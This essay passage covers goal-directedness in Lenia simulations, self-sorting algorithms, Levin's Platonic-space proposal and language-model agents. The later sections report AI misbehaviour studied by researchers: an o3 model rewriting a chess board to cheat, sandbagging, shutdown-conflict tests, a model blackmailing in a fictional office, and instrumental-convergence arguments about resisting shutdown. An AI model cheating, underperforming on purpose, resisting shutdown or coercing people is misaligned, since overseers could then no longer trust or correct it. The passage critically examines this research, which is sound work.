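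Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that gravity is one of the constraints. The blind searcher must obey the same constraints, so it would roll downhill too, and the ball's K would fall to 0. But the amoeba's chemistry is also physics, and someone could count it as a constraint too. The formula does not specify which parts of the physics belong to the problem and which to the system solving it. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that researchers must make such choices and argue that, to use K, they at least have to make them openly.

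The ball is also a problem for a more general theory of goals by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, which *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) discusses. An attractor is a state, or group of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points, and its basin is the set of those starting points. For Heylighen, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of the basin. This explains why such systems persist and why they reach the same end from different starting points. But a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl after a push, and Heylighen does not want to say that it has a goal, so he restricts goals to systems far from equilibrium, which need a continuing flow of energy to stay as they are.

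Cool and colleagues, who include Levin, find this restriction too narrow because it excludes systems such as Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid that has no variable for energy. Every cell in the grid holds a value between 0 and 1 and updates it by the same rule, based on the values around it. Some patterns, called creatures, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. The team removed parts of the grid from the calculation, so that nearby cells received no information from them, and started four creatures in ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the missing regions, although nobody had designed them to, while the fourth usually died on contact.

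The team then blocked small patches within each creature to see what made it turn. A creature made a large turn only after a long recovery in which its shape became badly distorted, and the patches that caused large turns lay next to those that killed it. Cool and colleagues explain this in terms of attractors. A creature's rules restore its shape but not its direction, so it can recover from a disturbance that nearly destroys its shape and end up heading a different way. They acknowledge that the new direction would not necessarily lead away from danger. They suggest that the geometry of a system's basin of attraction might one day yield a measure of goal-directedness, with balls low on the scale and animals much higher.

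Until someone constructs such a measure, the barrier test separates the cases better than K or Heylighen's definition does. If an experimenter puts a ridge across the track, the ball never gets past it to the bottom, while the random walker eventually does. The ball's K drops from 2 to below 0. An amoeba that crawled around an obstacle would keep most of its K. Chis-Ciure and Levin define intelligence as reaching a goal despite unforeseen obstacles, so measuring K before and after adding an obstacle would suit their definition, but they did not do this for the amoeba.

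### Numbers that sort themselves

Levin's best-known model does include obstacles. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied procedures that computer science students learn for putting a list of numbers in order. They chose sorting because a developing animal also has to arrange its parts in order from head to tail. Normally, one central procedure moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number, which they call a cell, its own copy of a rule, and let all the cells act at once:

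- A bubble cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- An insertion cell swaps only to the left, and only when all the cells to its left are already in order.
- A selection cell aims first for the leftmost position. It swaps with the cell there if that cell is larger, and otherwise aims one position further to the right.

Lists of 100 cells sorted themselves under each rule. The team then froze up to three cells. Some frozen cells could not start a swap but could take part in one, and others could not move at all. No rule checked whether a swap had worked, yet the self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than the centrally sorted ones. With one frozen but movable cell, the bubble lists had no errors on average, because neighbours could move the frozen cell into place. With three immovable cells, the bubble lists averaged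 5.37 errors, compared with 2.91 for the selection lists.

Zhang and colleagues were more interested in what they call delayed gratification, the ability to move away from a goal temporarily to get closer to it later. They measured a list's order by the percentage of cells in the right order relative to their neighbour. Whenever this percentage fell and then rose, they subtracted the fall from the rise and divided the difference by the fall. A drop of two points followed by a gain of three therefore scores 0.5. The average score for bubble lists rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, and for insertion lists from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection lists showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues concluded that bubble and insertion lists backtrack more when there are more frozen cells to get around.

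This conclusion depends on how the study measured order. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. If a bubble cell swaps the 4 and the 1, the list becomes 2, 1, 4, 3 and only one neighbouring pair is in order, which counts as a setback by the study's measure. But computer scientists usually count every pair of numbers that is in the wrong order, whether or not the two are neighbours. The swap reduces that count from three to two, and two more swaps sort the list. Bubble and insertion cells only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, so every swap reduces the count by exactly one, with or without frozen cells.

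The study's data confirm this. A random list of 100 different numbers has an average of 2,475 pairs in the wrong order, and Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,449 swaps for bubble lists and 2,483 for insertion lists. Measured by the number of pairs in the wrong order, then, these lists never become less sorted. Selection cells can jump over many others, so they can make real detours, but these did not increase consistently with the number of obstacles.

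### Clustering that nobody programmed

The second surprise came from lists in which cells followed different rules. Zhang and colleagues assigned the rules at random and tracked the share of neighbouring cells that followed the same one. Cells could not detect which rule their neighbours followed. In lists with two rules, the share was 50% at the start. It had to return to 50% at the end, because a cell's final position depends only on its number. In between, it rose to 72% for bubble and selection cells, 69% for selection and insertion cells, and 65% for bubble and insertion cells.

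The increase is smaller than it looks. As a control, the team ran lists in which the two types of cell had different labels but followed the same rule. The share in these lists also rose above 50%, peaking at 57% to 65%, as expected for the highest point in a fluctuating series. The real mixtures clustered 4 to 12 percentage points more than their matching controls.

Zhang and colleagues also found a likely cause. Selection lists need fewer than half as many swaps as the others, so selection cells tend to reach their places early and gather there while the slower cells catch up. The team tested this with lists in which each number appeared ten times, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list. Clusters lasted to the end in mixtures that included selection cells, but not in mixtures of bubble and insertion cells, which work at similar speeds. The small effect in those mixtures may have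 a similar cause, since insertion cells must wait for the cells on their left while bubble cells can start at once.

The forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, by vladiim, summarises an objection to the study's premise from the podcaster Brett Hall. He argues that running the sorting rules separately for each number creates a new system, so the results reveal nothing about the familiar algorithms. Researchers have also known since Conway's Game of Life in 1970 that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair complaint about the study's novelty, but it doesn't settle whether any of the patterns is a goal.

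Levin's own test suggests that clustering is not a goal. If an experimenter shuffled the bubble and insertion cells within a run of fives in a sorted list, the clusters would not re-form, because neither kind of cell moves past an equal number. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such behaviour can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 69%, but a system is not aiming for a peak value if it does not restore that value after a disturbance. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, Levin likened the clustering to a hidden motive and told Solms, a neuropsychologist, that the sorting code is "not an explicit goal-directed loop at all".

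Sorting is a better candidate for a goal. Each bubble cell compares itself with its neighbours and moves until it finds nothing to correct, much as a thermostat does, although nothing monitors the order of the whole list. If order is the goal, a list of mixed cells should also end up sorted, and Zhang and colleagues found that it does. When they set one type of cell to sort upwards and the other downwards, the list settled into a disordered compromise between the two. But anyone who has read the rules can make the same predictions without mentioning goals. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed describing the process as minimising an energy function, as physicists do for other systems. He said that such a description acquires a teleology "in conversation, but only in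 conversation", though he thought it could be very useful there.

Goal language was useful in this study mainly as a source of questions. It led Zhang and colleagues to break cells and mix rules, which programmers have little reason to do. It also led them to predict that combining stem cells from two flatworm species in one body would produce a patchwork worm, with each patch having the character of one species. A failed prediction would count against the model, but a successful one would not show that the cells had a goal of clustering.

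### Patterns from outside physics

Levin now gives a much bolder explanation of such behaviour. In *Ingressing Minds* (2026), he asks where newly engineered beings get their abilities if natural selection never acted on those beings. One example is the "anthrobot", a small cluster of human cells that swims about and starts to repair damaged nerve tissue, which Natalie Wolchover describes in *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Levin answers that bodies and machines receive patterns from a non-physical space, like the one in which Platonists believe mathematical truths exist. He proposes that some of these patterns are kinds of minds, and that a mind is related to its body as a mathematical fact is to the physical events it constrains. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he says his group has found such patterns at work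 in "very minimal computational systems".

The sorting study is poor evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues wrote that there is "no magic" in it and that everything that happens follows from the rules. Given the rules, the starting list and the order in which the cells act, the clusters have to form. Mathematics helps explain what happens, such as why bubble lists need about 2,475 swaps. But people can do the same calculation and get the same answer whether or not they think numbers exist in a realm of their own.

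Levin admits that he can't refute the simpler view that such regularities are just features of the physical world. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation with David Resnik 1*, he called that view defeatist because on it discoveries are a "random grab bag of surprises". He said it is more useful to assume a structured space that scientists can explore. Resnik replied that some philosophies of mathematics also place mathematical patterns in the physical world. Scientists could still study the patterns systematically on such a view, so Levin's complaint doesn't show that a separate realm is needed.

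In *Platonic space* (Levin, 2025), Levin described an early draft and called his ideas speculative and "very much in flux". He was more confident by the following March. In *A short argument on Platonic Space* (Levin, 2026), he explained that he had thought about the limits of physicalism for over 40 years and had begun to speak publicly only because the ideas could now drive new research. The response has been largely hostile. Quanta Magazine quotes his remark that, of all his unpopular positions, this one "has by far generated the most pushback".

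The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne admires Levin's earlier work on why bodies differ between left and right. But in *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology* (2026), he writes that Levin has "jumped the rails" by replacing natural processes and evolution with a quasi-mystical realm. This overstates the proposal, since Levin adds his patterns to the influence of genes and environment. Coyne's complaint that it is unclear how the realm operates is more justified. Some philosophers are more sympathetic. *Dialogue with Michael Levin*, on the blog footnotes2plato, compares the patterns to the "eternal objects" of Alfred North Whitehead, who held that the world selects among unchanging possibilities. Its author disagrees with Levin mainly about whether the physical world can change the forms.

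Biologists can reject Levin's proposal of a Platonic realm and still use his tests for goals. A target stored in the tissue of two-headed flatworms would explain why they regrow both heads, without any such realm. The proposal would gain support of its own if Levin could use a map of that realm to predict what a new kind of organism would do before anyone built it, and if biologists working only from its cells and their surroundings could not.

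## Whether AI systems have goals

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a harder case than sorting programs. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but nobody writes the rules by which the trained model produces text. Levin has discussed such systems mainly in connection with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

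In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, which he posted online as mlevin77, Levin argues that a system's intrinsic motivations may have little or nothing to do with what its algorithm forces it to do. He looks for a machine's "real mind" in what it does despite its design. A language model's sentences may suggest a speaker with matching preferences, while the system as a whole may contain a very different kind of mind that nobody has tried to find. He compares this to the human body, which has a brain hemisphere that can't speak and tissues whose goals nobody can yet ask about in words.

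Levin also doubts that anyone can align AI with "human values", because societies disagree about what those are. He compares the problem to raising children, who have tendencies their parents did not choose. He is encouraged that the first major unexpected ability his group found in anthrobots was healing, but he accepts that other new systems may be less benign. Disagreement about values matters less for alignment in the narrower sense, such as getting an AI system to leave a company's customers' files alone, which doesn't require agreement on what makes a good life.

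### Built-in behaviour and Levin's own definition

Levin and Resnik define a system as having goals if goal-based tools are useful when applied to it, regardless of where the goals came from. They include computer programs among possible agents, and they count a thermostat as an agent even though its designers built in everything it does. By the alignment post's standard, keeping a room warm reveals nothing about any mind the thermostat has, because its design forces it to do so.

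The two positions are consistent if "goal" covers everything that goal-based tools handle well and "intrinsic motivation" covers only what nobody built in. A language model that reliably carries out instructions would then have a goal, whatever other motivations it had. But if prediction and control are the test, Levin has no reason to treat behaviour that engineers trained into a model as less real than behaviour that surprised them.

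It is also hard to say what a trained network could do "despite" its design. Its output follows from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the input, and the random draws that select each word. Levin excludes both necessity and chance, which seems to rule out everything a network does. He may mean that a system acts against its designers' intentions, but such behaviour often has an ordinary cause. In *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, a talk at the Oxford Robotics Institute, Levin listed the usual sources of a machine's motivations as a designed algorithm, learning from rewards, simulated evolution and physics. A model that learns to cheat because its training rewarded high scores has picked up an unintended goal by learning from rewards. Levin's stronger claim needs a motivation that none of these sources explains, and the clustering in his sorting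 study is a poor candidate because it fails his own test for a goal.

In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, an essay for Noema, Levin calls it premature to say where any given AI belongs on the spectrum of minds, because nobody has a good definition of true intelligence. His own method does not need one, because it treats a system's place on his scale of persuadability as a hypothesis that may turn out too high or too low, as he explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*. Researchers can already test such hypotheses on language models. People redirect these models every day with ordinary sentences, which puts the models near the human end of the scale for many tasks. His warning about text still applies to what a model writes about its own motives, since a system that responds well to language can still describe itself inaccurately.

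### The dispute among AI researchers

Much of the concern about advanced AI rests on an argument called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both would help it succeed. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) write that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for an AI to use unsafe means towards a longer-term goal. They also treat goal-directedness as a property that a model carries from one task to the next. Bostrom's argument needs some stability of this kind, because a model whose goals changed with every prompt would have little reason to gather resources for later.

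In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a particular model of agents fits a system. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be seeking that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its behavior is consistent with all three. The goal may also lie partly outside the mouse, which might be looking only for something yellow. Experimenters can narrow the possibilities, for example by feeding the mouse first or painting the cheese blue, though they could always propose a finer distinction, as they could with most scientific hypotheses.

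Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave their weights to a classifier, which could not identify the task each network had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. That conclusion goes too far, because networks with very different weights can behave alike. Each network may represent its task in its own way, leaving no common pattern for the classifier to find.

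In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute examine claims that AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want. They ask researchers to exclude simpler explanations first, and compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such feats without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs.

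Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in studies of AI. In research on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the experimenters had told or trained models to give wrong answers, so the models may simply have been following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, and these may just have been bad moves. In other experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs, then tell it to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless story, such as one with contradictory advice about which dessert to recommend.

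They also discuss the idea that a language model plays roles. An actor who convincingly plays a gangster doesn't show that he wants to break people's knees, and similarly, a model that blackmails someone in a fictional office may behave quite differently in other settings. Others believe that models have stable goals, and researchers can partly test the disagreement by changing the story and seeing whether the same goal reappears.

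The demand for simpler explanations resembles Morgan's Canon, which Levin and Resnik reject. Still, both they and Summerfield and colleagues refuse to infer intelligence from complex or lifelike behaviour alone. The two sides differ more over what to assume at the start. Summerfield and colleagues begin with the simpler explanation, while Levin and Resnik want no bias in either direction.

A model that gets round obstacles to carry out an instruction has a goal in the cybernetic sense, even though it is following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI agents, models that act by using software tools, already set themselves intermediate goals, such as downloading a program they need. They question the evidence for harmful goals that nobody supplied, and asking for good evidence of such goals is not teleophobia.

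### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The method considers a range of imaginary mice that all want the cheese but differ in competence, and selects the one that best predicts the real mouse. In this case, that is a mouse that also chooses correctly 80% of the time. The score compares the two sets of predictions, using natural logarithms:

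MEG = average of [ln(probability of the actual move under the goal model) − ln(probability under random choice)]

The result for this mouse is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because MEG does not distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it.

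MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simple simulated agents crossing a grid beside a cliff. Scores for the intended goal fell as the agents' moves became more random. They also fell when the team enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it.

MEG has the same difficulty with a rolling ball as K. If a researcher treats each step of the ball as a choice between left and right, the ball always steps towards the bottom and gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the researcher's choice of variables, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour. They also warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text. Any completely predictable behaviour fits the "goal" of behaving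 in exactly that way, so a high score would mean nothing. This is a more precise reason than Levin's for looking beyond the text.

Everitt and colleagues measured language models directly and tried to separate effort from ability:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The team first tested how accurately the model estimated one block's height when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the full task. Suppose random towers averaged 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and its actual towers averaged 16.5. Its score would be 0.75,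 because it achieved 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres of improvement over random towers.

Most of the eight models scored below the maximum on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take them. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

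The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks and in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This is some evidence for the stable property that the argument about AI risk depends on. But Everitt and colleagues tested only goals they had set in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

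Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids with obstacles towards a goal square, and also examined the model's internal representations. The model chose a best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids (seven squares wide) and 79% on the largest (15 squares wide). Rotating a grid or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, as one would expect if the position of the goal guided the model's moves.

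When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The team also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. A probe could reconstruct a rough map of the grid, placing the model and the goal on average less than two squares from their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from the lack of a goal. But some of these moves would match the map by chance, since only four moves are possible,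 and the model's moves generally fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

Finding the goal square's position inside the model does not show that it is a setpoint, because the prompt gives that position and the model might carry it whether or not it was trying to get there. A stronger test is to alter the supposed target and see whether behaviour follows, as Durant's team tried to do in flatworms. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from grids where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points they had probed did not shift the model's choices. The choices shifted only when the team changed all the layers at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it gave its move. Changing the grid processing is close to showing the model a different grid, and changing the activity just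 before the move is close to overwriting its decision, so neither result locates a stored target.

### An illustration: the blocked agent

Such tests could apply to a hypothetical AI agent that compiles a company's sales report from a database every Monday. One Monday, the agent can't connect to the database. A goal model describes the agent as trying to deliver an accurate report, while an imitation model describes it as doing whatever usually comes next in the text it learned from.

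| Situation | Goal model predicts | Imitation model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The database refuses the connection | The agent looks for the figures elsewhere | The agent does what usually follows such an error, such as trying again, apologising or finding a way round |
| The obstacle takes a form unlike anything in training | The agent still looks for another source | The agent's behaviour becomes erratic |
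| A colleague has already delivered the report | The agent stops | The agent may go through the usual steps anyway |

The refused connection alone does not distinguish between the two models, because people often write about working around problems. The other two situations are more informative. GPT-OSS-20B had mixed results on comparable tests. It handled rotated grids but also collected a key it did not need. Predicting a real agent may require both models.

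On either model, an instruction is the easiest intervention to try. A manager can tell the agent in one sentence to stop and report whenever the database is unavailable. If the agent keeps looking for a workaround, its developers can retrain it, which takes many examples and a lot of computing. Editing the network would probably take the most work, because someone would first have to find out what to edit.

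An agent that stops when told to belongs near the human end of Levin's scale, at least for this task. But a pure imitator might also stop, since people in its training text often stop when told to. The easiest intervention that works therefore shows how to control the agent without settling whether it was pursuing a goal.

### Firm goals and costly mistakes

A system can pursue a goal persistently and still be easy to redirect, as a thermostat is. Behaviour that is hard to stop also need not serve a goal. Some of the weaker models that Everitt and colleagues tested got stuck in loops, measuring the same block again and again, which could be mistaken for determination. Developers generally want an agent that persists when a website crashes but stops when an authorised person tells it to. A test of persistence does not show whether the agent will stop when told, so they need to test that separately,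 for example by cancelling a task when the agent has almost finished it.

AI researchers have already taken up Levin's complaint about one-sided caution. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) draw on his work to name two opposite errors, "Artificial Mind Blindness" and "Artificial Mind Projection", and propose avoiding both by measuring how an AI system behaves under varied conditions. The consequences of these errors are different when safety is at stake, because overlooking an agent's harmful goal could allow irreversible damage, whereas overlooking a tissue's abilities may delay a treatment.

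Summerfield and colleagues argue that high stakes don't justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming, because researchers who let the stakes influence how they read the evidence invite groupthink and damage the field's credibility. They are right about the evidence, but the stakes can still influence what precautions people take. A company can keep an agent away from critical systems even if it thinks the agent probably has no hidden goal. Wrongly suspecting an agent of scheming can also make systems less safe. If an agent deletes files because two of its instructions conflict, its developers might spend months looking for a secret motive while the conflicting instructions remain in place.
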